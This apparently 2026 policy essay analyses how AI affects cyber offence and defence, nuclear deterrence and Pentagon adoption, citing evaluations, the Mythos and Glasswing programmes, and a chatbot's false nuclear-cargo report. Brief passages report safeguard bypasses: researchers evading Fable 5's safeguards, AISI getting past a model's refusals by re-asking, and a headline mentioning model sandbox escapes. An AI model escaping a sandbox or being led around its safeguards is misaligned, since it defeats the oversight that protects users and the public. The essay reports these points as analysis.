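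Alarms could greatly reduce the success rate of an attack with many steps. Suppose that each of the 32 steps carries a 5 per cent chance of alerting a defender, who then throws the intruder out. The chance of completing all 32 unnoticed is about 19 per cent, so a model that finished 60 per cent of its attempts on an undefended network would finish only about 12 per cent on a network with these alarms. Those odds are poor for a spy who needs to get into a particular ministry, but a criminal who tries a hundred companies and does not care which of them pay would still get into about twelve.

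Attacks on real companies broadly fit this picture. In October 2026 Reuters reported that one criminal had used AI agents to break into more than 100 companies, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of “Hackpocalypse”*. A month later Google said it had found attackers using AI to discover and exploit flaws for the first time without human involvement in those stages. Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks* notes that Google distinguished this from a fully autonomous intrusion, and that automated tools can leave recognisable traces, which makes some attacks easier to detect. The evidence that AI helps attackers find weak targets is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it can defeat a good security team.

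### Who received the model first

Anthropic named eleven outside launch partners for its access programme, Project Glasswing, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, all based in the United States. More than forty other organisations that build or maintain important software also received access. A draft announcement that leaked beforehand had warned of models that would "far outpace the efforts of defenders", according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. The programme was meant to give defenders a head start, since attackers can't use a flaw that defenders have already fixed.

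In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water and healthcare. The Financial Times reported that they included Samsung and NATO (cited in 9to5Mac, 2026). Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people.

Countries without access to Mythos Preview also benefited. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model, and a Firefox user in China could install the same update as one in California. With EternalBlue, by contrast, one government's secret left computers around the world exposed. But a foreign bank or power company that writes its own software gets no such help with that software unless somebody lets it use the model.

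Other governments also had some reason for concern. Anthropic has promised selected US government agencies earlier access to its most powerful models for testing, and outsiders cannot tell whether those agencies are checking safeguards or collecting flaws for their own use.

Finding flaws was much easier than fixing them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that the company and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. Anthropic separately scanned over a thousand open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Volunteers maintain many of these projects. Outside experts and Anthropic checked 1,752 of the flaws that the AI model Mythos Preview had rated serious. About 91 per cent were real, but only 62 per cent were serious.

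By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of all kinds to open-source projects and knew of 97 fixes, according to Anthropic figures quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). Anthropic explained the low number of fixes by saying that maintainers were still early in the 90 days that finders customarily allow before making a flaw public. That explanation looks weaker now, because the security company VulnCheck counted only 202 fixes five months into the project, when the 90 days had passed for every flaw reported by May. The true number is probably higher, since some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it.

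Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found the low number of fixes suspicious and objected that Anthropic would not release the details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. AISI's results only partly support this last claim. Mythos Preview clearly did better than Anthropic's earlier models, but GPT-5.5 finished the 32-step attack as often as the first version of Mythos Preview had.

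The main constraint was a shortage of people to check and fix the flaws the model found. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they could not keep up. Companies fixed their own code much faster. In three weeks, Anthropic's customers used a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.7, to fix more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview but only $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The credits can pay for writing patches as well as finding flaws, but more money for maintainers would probably have protected more people, including those in countries with no access to the model.

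### The suspension of June 2026

On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted partners and Fable 5 to the public. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards against misuse. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block every foreign national, in the United States or abroad, from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut the models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known use of US export controls of this kind.

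The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), tests showed that several weaker models could find the same flaws, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If so, the order denied America's allies a capability that a Chinese company already offered. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it also trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases.

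Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide the next day, while foreign partners were still waiting for Mythos 5. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026).

Foreign defenders lost little in those weeks because the order did not cover Anthropic's older models. But their governments had learned that Washington could cut off, without notice, a tool they were starting to rely on. Jones (2026) reported in *US clampdown on Anthropic models sends EU sovereignty surge into overdrive* that the European Commission said the episode showed why the European Union needed technological autonomy. French and Dutch politicians from rival camps, including Gabriel Attal, Jordan Bardella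 and Geert Wilders, made similar demands (AI Frontiers, *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, 2026). Kim (2026), writing from South Korea in *Mythos Export Controls?*, described allies as realising that they urgently needed their own AI.

The law professor Théodore Christakis argues that Europeans should not read the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against them. He is probably right, since a plan to pressure allies would hardly have begun by shutting out American customers too. But a hospital that loses its protection is equally exposed whether Washington meant to harm it or not, so a prudent government would look for a second supplier. The order therefore hurts the United States as well. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models*, points out that the same administration was trying to persuade other countries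 to buy American AI.

China lost much less, because Anthropic already refused to sell its models there. Chinese commentators had long argued that American restrictions push their country to build its own technology, and they could now cite the order as another example. ETV Bharat (2026) reports that Google has since found a China-linked group building its own automated attack tool for espionage. The tool is weak evidence of a response to the June order or to Mythos, since Chinese spies would want one anyway.

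### How long the lead lasts

In July 2026 AISI compared the two best open-weight models, both Chinese, with closed American ones. On short hacking tasks, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best American models released four months earlier. On the simulated network attacks, which AISI treats as weaker evidence because it has few of them, GLM-5.2 matched a model almost seven months older. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* therefore puts the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

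The Chinese models were also cheaper. A full attempt at the 32-step attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4 Pro, although V4 Pro did not get as far. V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past this by asking again.

If the same gap applied to Mythos Preview, anyone could have had a similar model between August and November 2026. AISI warns against assuming this, because the two Chinese models had caught up only with American models released before the jump in April. British and American testers also found Kimi K3, the strongest Chinese model of July, well behind in hacking. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. That guess is more cautious, but Anthropic has a product to promote. The lead over American competitors was much shorter, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came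 out in the same month as Mythos Preview.

A rival does not have to wait for an open-weight model. The hackers of 2025 used Claude, and criminals now break into companies' cloud accounts to use the AI services the companies pay for. The gap of 4 to 7 months is better understood as the time before anyone can use a capability unsupervised, and skilled attackers may get some use out of it much earlier.

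### Does AI favour attack or defence?

The events of October 2026 are the best argument that AI favours attack. Several researchers using AI had found a way to take over websites that run on PHP, a programming language used by about 70 per cent of the sites whose language outsiders can identify. The maintainers planned to release a fix on 21 October, but Amazon saw attackers exploiting the flaw as early as 17 October, according to the blogger thezvi in *The Hackening*. One security team heard only that a PHP problem was coming, and found the flaw the same night by asking a model to look for serious flaws in PHP. After the maintainers announced the problem, the internet company Cloudflare detected millions of attempts to exploit it, and many sites, including government ones, went offline as a precaution.

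Attackers can use a patch to find the flaw it fixes, so releasing one can increase the risk to anyone slow to install it. Writing an exploit typically took about three weeks in the RAND study, but Google has seen an AI system do it within hours of a patch, with nobody directing it. Google also counted 22 exploits of previously unknown flaws in August 2026, up from a monthly average of 8 in 2025. Better detection could account for some of the increase.

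Poorly maintained equipment is especially exposed. Researchers at the security company Claroty used AI to write working exploits for supermarket refrigeration systems in 28 minutes for about $6. A wave of AI-assisted attacks has hit Japanese and South Korean companies, which did not build the models used.

Defenders have some lasting advantages, however. They can search their code before they release it, and they do not have to hide while they look. A fix also protects every user who installs it, while an attacker has to break into each network separately. AI may also make secret stockpiles of flaws less useful. Outsiders seldom rediscovered the flaws that RAND studied, but many people running similar models over the same code will probably find many of the same flaws, as several teams did with PHP. A government that hid another EternalBlue would then have less reason to expect the secret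 to last five years.

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe's *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) explains how both arguments can be right at different times. In its model of software flaws, increased investment by both attackers and defenders helps attackers at first and defenders later. When both sides search little, they tend to find different flaws, so more searching gives attackers more flaws that defenders have missed. Once both sides search thoroughly, defenders have found nearly every flaw that attackers find.

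As a simplified example, suppose a program has 100 flaws and each side independently has the same chance, *p*, of finding any one of them. If defenders fix everything they find, attackers will have, on average, 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*) flaws to use. The last column of the table assumes instead that defenders fix only 8 per cent of what they find, roughly the share of reported open-source flaws that VulnCheck could confirm as fixed.

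| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Usable flaws if defenders fix all they find | Usable flaws if defenders fix 8 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 9 | 10 |
| **50%** | 25 | 48 |
| **90%** | 9 | 84 |

In this version, more searching eventually helps defenders only if they fix more than half of what they find. The 8 per cent figure understates the share of flaws fixed, because maintainers had not finished and some fixes go unannounced. Still, it suggests that open-source software is a long way from the point at which better AI makes it safer. A company like Mozilla, which fixed hundreds of flaws in a single release, may already have reached that point. The calculation also leaves out new flaws, which programmers and the AI systems that now write much of their code keep adding.

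Whether fixes arrive in time depends on how quickly the technology spreads. Suppose defenders start searching for flaws the day a new model appears, and half of the remaining vulnerable machines are patched each month once a fix is ready. The table shows how many machines are still vulnerable when everyone gets a similar model, 4 or 7 months later by AISI's estimates.

| Time until a patch is ready | Still vulnerable if the model spreads after 4 months | Still vulnerable if it spreads after 7 months |
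|---|---|---|
| **2.5 months** | 35% | 4% |
| **5.5 months** | 100% | 35% |

Having the patch ready three months sooner does as much good here as delaying the model's spread by three months, and it is much less likely to alarm other countries because it takes nothing away from them. A maintainer typically needs only about two weeks to fix a serious flaw that Mythos Preview has found, so most of the time that could be saved is in checking reports and getting them to someone with time to act.

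The example optimistically assumes that nobody attacks before the model spreads. Attackers who can turn a patch into an exploit within hours may not wait, so users also need to install patches much faster than they do now. Maintainers will also have little time to catch up between models. In November Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, which it says is even better at finding flaws (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

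## AI that could find or stop nuclear weapons

AI could help a state find hidden nuclear weapons, shoot down missiles or disrupt the networks that carry launch orders. A rival that learned of such a capability would have to doubt whether it could still deter an attack. That doubt could last a long time, because a government may need decades to replace missile submarines that can be tracked, whereas a company can often repair a software flaw within weeks.

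Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike forces, because a state that could destroy all of its rival's weapons in one strike would not have to fear retaliation. Missiles became accurate enough to hit fixed silos long ago, so nuclear powers hid weapons at sea or moved them around on trucks. Weapons that survive an attack can retaliate only if the order to fire reaches them and their warheads get past any defences.

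### Missile defence and multiple warheads

In the 1960s the Soviet Union began building an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system around Moscow. Shooting down missiles hurts nobody directly, but American planners had to assume that fewer of their warheads would get through. One answer was the MIRV, or multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle, which lets one missile send several warheads to different targets. Time's *Busload of Megatons* reported that the new Minuteman III missile would carry up to three warheads, along with chaff to confuse Soviet radar. The Pentagon justified the missile partly as a hedge against a full-scale Soviet defence.

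American planners prepared to overcome Soviet missile defences before they knew how good those defences were. Manteuffel, in *An enigma behind the curtain*, describes how intelligence analysts struggled to work out whether installations near Tallinn, in Soviet-ruled Estonia, could stop missiles or only aircraft; they turned out to be for aircraft. According to Unredacted's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (2017), the US Strategic Air Command set aside about a tenth of its intercontinental missiles to destroy Soviet defences, even though planners knew of ways to get warheads past them. A top-secret paper of 1969, *Col. Wood's Papers on the ABM Study*, concluded that the United States had already built or planned enough to overwhelm a far larger defence than its intelligence agencies expected.

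MIRVs also gave both sides a reason to strike first. If two rivals each have 100 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying a silo, disarming the other side takes 200 warheads. Neither side can do that with one warhead per missile, but with three, an attacker needs only 67 missiles and has 33 left in reserve. The Soviet Union later fitted its own MIRVs, and South Asian Voices' *SAV Review Series* recounts that American opponents of the SALT II arms treaty then cited the danger to American silos as a reason to reject it.

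In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty. Its strict limits covered research and development as well as deployment (Burr, 2001, *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*). According to the National Security Archive, the two countries agreed in 1974 to keep only one defensive site each, and Congress soon closed the American site in North Dakota.

If fear of missile defences had been the main reason for MIRVs, both sides could have stopped deploying them after the treaty. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary for most of the 1960s, described the arms race as a cycle of action and reaction between offence and defence. Michael Krepon, an American arms control specialist writing on the blog Arms Control Wonk (2016), objects that the race "didn't skip a beat" after the treaty. He attributes American MIRVs mainly to the Soviet challenge and to counterforce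 targeting, which means aiming at an enemy's nuclear weapons instead of its cities. A declassified American history, *MIRV* (1976), raised the question of why the Soviet Union was fitting them when its missiles faced no extensive American defence. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), a think tank that favours stronger nuclear forces, disputes the more general idea that American programmes set off arms races.

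Krepon takes a more moderate view in *Why MIRV?*. He argues that action and reaction still matter, and points out that China had begun fitting MIRVs after holding back for three decades. Soviet defences probably helped to start the American programme, and counterforce targeting kept it going after the treaty removed that reason. This is discouraging for any government that hopes to develop an alarming capability now and calm its rivals later by giving it up.

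### What it takes to find every submarine

Submarines are the hardest nuclear forces to find. AI could help locate them by combining faint signals from many sensors. Suppose a state has five submarines at sea and a rival finds each one independently with a probability of 0.5. The rival's chance of finding all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent. If the probability rises to 0.9, that chance rises to 59 per cent. This still leaves a 41 per cent chance that at least one submarine escapes, and a single submarine can carry dozens of warheads.

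Multiplying the probabilities makes sense if the rival has to find each submarine separately, but a breakthrough in sensing would expose the whole fleet at once. Suppose there is an even chance that the rival has secretly built a sensor that finds each submarine 95 per cent of the time. Without the sensor, it finds each one 5 per cent of the time. The rival still has a 50 per cent chance of finding any one submarine, but its chance of finding all five is now 39 per cent.

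| | Chance of finding any one submarine | Chance of finding all five | Chance of finding all ten, in a larger fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Independent searches** | 50% | 3% | 0.1% |
| **Better independent searches** | 90% | 59% | 35% |
| **One sensor that may or may not exist** | 50% | 39% | 30% |

Doubling the fleet therefore protects well against searches that have to find each submarine independently, but does little against a sensor that works on every submarine. The country would do better to add weapons that the same sensor cannot find, such as bombers or mobile missiles.

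The possibility of such a sensor also makes a single loss much more alarming. If the rival searches for each submarine independently, with a 50 per cent chance of finding it, then after it finds one, the chance that it can find the other four is only 6 per cent. If the owner suspects a sensor like the one in the example, it would put that chance at 77 per cent. During a crisis, one unexplained sinking could persuade a government that it is about to lose its whole fleet.

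*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju et al., 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes a scenario in which AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster than before by 2030. By 2040 the field has made a century of progress, and the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines has not yet gone on its first deployment. Sensing is already fifty years beyond the level otherwise expected by the time that submarine retired.

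The scenario is an illustration and doesn't predict dates. A tenfold acceleration is easier to imagine in software than at sea, where somebody has to build sensors, spread them across an ocean and test them. The same research could also help submarines hide, but navies design submarines to serve for decades and would struggle to respond even to a much smaller acceleration. A sensor meant for a large rival's fleet could also threaten smaller nuclear powers. Britain, for example, usually has only one missile submarine at sea.

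### Geist and Lohn on mobile missiles

RAND's *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) was an early and influential statement of these worries. It drew on three workshops at which nuclear specialists and AI researchers discussed the world of 2040. Its main example was the truck-mounted missile, which Russia and China rely on heavily.

Even an attacker with perfect tracking software needs weapons that arrive quickly. A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour could, after ten minutes, be anywhere within 6.7 kilometres of where the attacker last saw it, an area of about 140 square kilometres. After five minutes the area is only 35 square kilometres. By RAND's calculations, covering one launcher with missiles that take ten minutes to arrive would require three 475-kiloton warheads or five 100-kiloton ones. A hundred launchers would require 300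 of the larger warheads. Accurate cruise missiles fired from nearby would need only one or two warheads per launcher, and conventional weapons might be enough at very short range.

Geist and Lohn considered this kind of targeting extremely difficult, but argued that a tracking system can be destabilising if others merely believe it works. They suggested that a nearly effective system might be more dangerous than one that already works. One possible reason is that a state that expects to lose its weapons soon may be tempted to use them while it can.

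The harm can also reach countries the system's owner was not targeting. Geist and Lohn noted that the United States wanted to track a minor nuclear power's mobile missiles. Russia and China feared that the same technology would later threaten their own more sophisticated forces. A tool that makes America safer from North Korea, for instance, could therefore make Russia and China more likely to build weapons aimed at America.

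Groups at the workshops disagreed about whether AI could track an enemy's launchers. One group, made up mostly of nuclear specialists, thought it could. Another, which included a prominent expert on AI-generated fakes, replied that most learning systems are easy to fool, so a state could hide its launchers by feeding the tracker misleading data. A state confident in such tricks would feel safer. But the same weakness could tempt a state to attack if it believed it could make a rival's warning system mistake the incoming attack for something harmless.

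### Fearon's objection

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon explains why he doubts that AI could overcome a nuclear power's countermeasures. An attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile missiles, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at nearly the same time, without having been able to rehearse the operation in real conditions. If the victim had 200 weapons and the attacker had an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying all 200 would be only about 13 per cent.

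The targeted country can also make its arsenal harder to find or disable. It can build decoys and choose patrol routes at random, since no computer can predict a random choice before it is made. It can disconnect launch systems from outside networks and protect radio messages with printed tables of random codes. If submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could move their missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where hunters could not follow them. Fearon adds that disabling a rival's communications would help only temporarily, so an attacker would also have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the rival restored them.

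He is equally sceptical about perfect missile defence. Attackers can overwhelm interceptors with decoys or use weapons that change course unpredictably. They can also avoid missiles by smuggling small nuclear weapons into the enemy's country or sending them by sea. In a 2023 book, Geist reached a similar conclusion about first strikes, arguing that combining the necessary sensor data may be too complex for any computer, although a problem that can't be solved perfectly can still have a good enough solution.

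These arguments are strong reasons to doubt that the first country with superintelligence could safely disarm the others. They are less reassuring about what states would do while trying to restore their deterrents. Some countermeasures take years, and others would frighten everyone. A bomb hidden in a rival's port would make retaliation certain, but someone could steal it or set it off by accident. Fearon acknowledges that efforts to restore a threatened deterrent may bring new dangers as well as costs. He considers a planned attack unlikely and worries more about two governments in an intense crisis, each afraid that the other will fire first.

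Two other contributors to the volume argue that fear alone can cause a war. Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whether or not it works. Miles Brundage warns that a state may feel it has to strike first if it thinks a rival is about to neutralise its deterrent. Rendall and colleagues make the same point in reply to Fearon: even an unjustified fear of a first strike might make states quick to fire in a crisis. A state could also strike its rival's AI project, as Katzke and Futerman warned.

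Fearon is probably right about what a cautious attacker could achieve, but his critics are right that a frightened government may act before it finds out. Together, these claims suggest that AI could make nuclear war more likely even if it never gave anyone a reliable way to win one.

### More warheads, faster launches and delegation

A state that doubts its second-strike force can build more weapons. Kimball (2026) writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the United States, China and Russia are all upgrading their arsenals to fill perceived gaps in deterrence, including by deploying more long-range weapons. This becomes a spiral if each keeps responding to the others' additions.

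A state can also plan to fire its missiles before enemy warheads land. Around 2000, Russia expected its mobile missiles to survive an attack and intended to scrap its large silo-based ones. Geist and Lohn think it changed its plans because it feared that the United States could track the mobile missiles. Russia then invested in the Sarmat, a large new silo-based missile that carries several warheads. One Sarmat can destroy several targets, so an enemy has good reason to hit it early, and Russia has good reason to launch it as soon as an attack seems to be under way.

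Firing on warning makes a country's survival depend on whether its rival correctly interprets an alarm. In an example with invented figures, a warning system catches 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in a thousand. In calm times, leaders put the chance of an attack on any given day at one in a million, so they should give an alarm only a 0.1 per cent chance of being real. In a crisis, when they fear a disarming strike and put the daily chance at one in a hundred, they should give the same alarm a 91 per cent chance of being real. Fear can therefore make a leader believe an alarm even when the equipment is no more reliable than before.

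In 1983 the Soviet warning system malfunctioned and falsely reported an American attack. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve more than a handful of missiles. Geist and Lohn suggest that AI could make such errors rarer. In the example, cutting false alarms to one day in 100,000 would be an improvement, but leaders in a crisis would then be 99.9 per cent sure of any alarm, so they would have even less reason to pause over a false one.

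Finally, a government that fears an attack on its leaders or communications can let field commanders or an automatic system order retaliation. Soviet leaders reportedly considered an automatic system, nicknamed the Dead Hand, that would launch missiles after an attack if it could not reach them. They seem to have chosen a version called Perimetr, which passed launch authority to field commanders but always required a human decision. According to Russian media, Perimetr still exists and uses some form of AI. Rendall and colleagues think automation might especially appeal to weaker states that are falling behind. These arrangements make retaliation more certain, but they make it harder for political leaders to stop a launch that started by mistake.

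### Russia, China and the Golden Dome

President Trump's planned missile shield, the Golden Dome, makes the prospect of AI that can find nuclear weapons more threatening, though it is not mainly an AI project. In May 2025 he said the shield would include interceptors in space and take three years and $175 billion to build. Liang (2025), in *China, Russia Sharpen ‘Golden Dome’ Missile Defense Critique*, reports that the Congressional Budget Office estimated the cost of space-based interceptors alone at $161 billion to $542 billion over 20 years. The office based those estimates on earlier plans to stop one or two North Korean missiles.

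Twelve days before Trump's announcement, Russia and China issued a joint statement warning of a scenario in which the United States would first attack their nuclear forces, perhaps with conventional weapons, and then use the shield to intercept a "radically weakened retaliatory strike". Suppose a country has 300 warheads and its rival's shield can stop 30. If the country launches them all, 270 get through. But if the rival first destroys 90 per cent of them, the shield can stop all 30 that remain. A tracking system and a missile shield can therefore be much more alarming together than either would be alone.

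CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster, also complained that Washington wanted the shield to defend against "evenly matched" opponents as well as weaker ones. Russia and China have missile defences of their own, including the Russian system around Moscow, but neither has announced plans for a shield over its whole territory. In May 2026 the two countries called the Golden Dome "a clear threat to strategic stability" (Wang, *China and Russia warn US Golden Dome poses ‘clear threat’ to stability*).

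Russia and China may genuinely fear an American missile shield even if it never works well. Angus King, a senator on the committee that oversees the shield programme, doubted that the United States could afford to stop the hundreds or thousands of missiles in a large attack. But Russian and Chinese planners have to prepare for the shield that America might have in twenty years, and for how well AI might find their weapons by then.

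Missile defence provides a precedent for responding to a rival's advance with a new weapon. The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002. Russia later revealed Status-6, now called Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone designed to carry a nuclear warhead to an enemy coast. Fearon thinks that the withdrawal and American missile defences contributed to the project. A drone far underwater can barely communicate, so it has to steer itself, which means Russia is using autonomy partly to counter an American advantage. Western observers saw Poseidon as a doomsday weapon, although Russia probably intended it for retaliation.

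Russia and China began their current build-ups before the Golden Dome, so it is too early to attribute any particular Russian or Chinese weapon to it. The diplomatic evidence is more direct. In 2025 the two governments said American policy had put "hardly surmountable obstacles" in the way of nuclear arms control. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. Three months later, Russia and China called the United States "irresponsible" for letting it lapse, according to the Asia Society's *Putin-Xi Summit Reveals Friction*. But Russia had suspended the treaty in 2023, according to SCEEUS's *The end of nuclear arms control?*, so the Golden Dome cannot explain its end. The shield may still make a replacement harder to negotiate.

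### Pledges on human control of launch

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have endorsed some form of human control over nuclear weapons. The table draws on the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, which the association last reviewed in July 2026. It lists no pledge by Israel or North Korea.

| State | Position |
|---|---|
| **United States** | A human stays "in the loop" in all cases for informing and carrying out the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons (2026) |
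| **Russia** | Human judgement plays "a decisive role", under strict oversight by the country's top leaders (2026) |
| **China** | People take ultimate responsibility, and all relevant weapons stay under human control (2025) |
| **Britain** | "Human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times (2022) |
| **France** | Human control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use (2022, noted again in 2026) |
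| **India** | Decisions about nuclear weapons stay under human control (2026) |
| **Pakistan** | Supports human control of decisions to use nuclear weapons and urges every nuclear state to endorse it |

The United States and China also affirmed the principle jointly when Presidents Biden and Xi met in November 2024. So none of the seven openly claims a right to let a machine start a nuclear war. This is valuable because a government that claimed that right would give its rivals a strong reason to claim it too.

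The pledges are vague and hard to verify, however. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2025) finds little clarity about what states mean by terms such as "human control" and "human in the loop". In 2024 Russia opposed putting "meaningful human control" and similar phrases into international agreements on military AI, because they have no clear definition in international law. The Arms Control Association reports that the major nuclear powers are not holding talks on how to put the principle into practice or enforce it. Nobody outside a country's command system can easily check whether the country keeps its pledge.

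A state could keep a promise to have a human in the loop and still do most of what makes a mistaken launch likely. That human could be a president with ten minutes to approve a launch on an AI system's advice, or a field commander who inherits launch authority under a system like Perimetr. In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) argue that governments need to manage the risks that remain even when a human makes the decision. Geist and Lohn expected people to trust AI advisers once the systems had played war games at a superhuman level, even though there is no data from a real nuclear exchange to train or test them on.

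Rules that gave leaders more time would address these risks more directly. Geist and Lohn suggest that states could agree not to deploy weapons suited to a disarming strike within a certain distance of a rival's mobile launchers. Inspectors can see missiles, ships and aircraft much more easily than they can examine software. Distance matters because, as the earlier calculation shows, an attacker whose missiles need ten minutes to arrive instead of five has to cover four times as much ground, however good its AI is. The United States would give up some of its ability to attack a rival's missiles, and Russia and China would have less reason to launch theirs at the first alarm.

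## The Pentagon's push for speed and a false report about a Chinese ship

A human who approves the use of force needs accurate information and enough time to check it. In the spring of 2026, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because a chatbot had misidentified its cargo. In January the Pentagon had adopted a strategy that treated slowness as the greater danger. No public evidence shows that the strategy caused the mistake, but the near miss is a useful test of the reasoning behind the strategy.

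### The January strategy

The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a guide for defence contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight, reports that the department issued three memoranda on AI, data and innovation on 9 January 2026 and that its secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave a speech three days later. In the main memorandum, widely known as the Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Strategy, the Department of War (2026) predicts that AI will redefine warfare over the next decade and calls the change "a race".

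Hegseth says the United States is already ahead of its adversaries in putting AI to military use, though the text never names China. He also bases his case for leading on American computing power, models, capital markets and two decades of combat data that no other military can replicate. As American companies improve their models, he wants the armed forces to adopt the new ones faster than an enemy can adapt.

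He ordered seven projects, with first demonstrations due within six months. The aim of one, Open Arsenal, is "turning intel into weapons in hours not years". Agent Network develops AI agents that help manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike. GenAI.mil gives leading American models to three million military and civilian staff, at every classification level.

Hegseth's key claim about risk is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He does not explain "alignment", which in AI research concerns a system's goals but in a memo about bureaucracy could also mean agreement between offices. He does not estimate either risk or give an example of a risk that would justify waiting. He tells officials to approach such trade-offs "as if we were at war".

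His instructions on testing are also ambiguous. He wants to eliminate "blockers" to testing, evaluation and certification, among other things, which could mean doing the same tests sooner or doing fewer of them. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement not set by statute, so it could drop some tests altogether. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that Hegseth said in his speech that the department now treated such barriers as "operational risks".

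The strategy requires suppliers to make their newest models deployable within 30 days of public release. Officials will measure how quickly projects deploy, how much people use them and what effect they have on missions. A benchmark for "model objectivity", which Hegseth connects with removing ideological "tuning", is the closest the public text comes to a measure of accuracy, though classified annexes may contain more.

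Hegseth also ordered that AI contracts permit "any lawful use", which removes limits that suppliers might otherwise set. Desmarais (2026) reports in *AI on the battlefield* that the Pentagon cancelled Anthropic's contract after the company refused to drop its guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team that is ahead uses its lead to take more precautions, but Hegseth treats America's lead as a reason to go faster. He argues that soldiers who use a tool will find its faults sooner than an office that studies it for years, and he wants feedback "within days not years". This is a sensible way to improve a tool for sorting supply records, where mistakes do little harm and somebody soon notices them, but a much worse way to learn whether a chatbot can identify nuclear components.

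Slow and badly connected systems can also lead to deaths. In late February 2026, a missile strike on an Iranian school killed an estimated 120 children. Investigators found that the US military had missed an analyst's note identifying the building as a school, and that its computer systems did not share information, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Better software might have gotten the note to the right person in time.

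### From a cargo list to aircraft in the air

Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story of the ship on 18 September in CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii had provided intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about it, and the chatbot wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, the analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

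The report circulated across the military, which prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the intelligence, discovered the chatbot's part in it and called off the operation. The use of AI in the report had evidently not been obvious to the people acting on it.

CNN's story relies on four unnamed sources, and retellings differ on how many of them confirmed each detail. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* attributes the preparations for boarding to two sources, while Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* attributes both the preparations and the detail that aircraft were in the air to all four. The incident happened in spring 2026, during the war with Iran, though Ynetnews dates it to "last spring", which could be read as 2025.

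Accounts also differ on how the chatbot got its information, and therefore on what went wrong. In Outlook India's version, the chatbot itself combined public information with secret intercepted signals. If so, it had access to classified data and was probably running on a government network. In The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, the analyst supplied the secret material. An analyst could have done that with any chatbot, and using a commercial one might also have exposed secrets.

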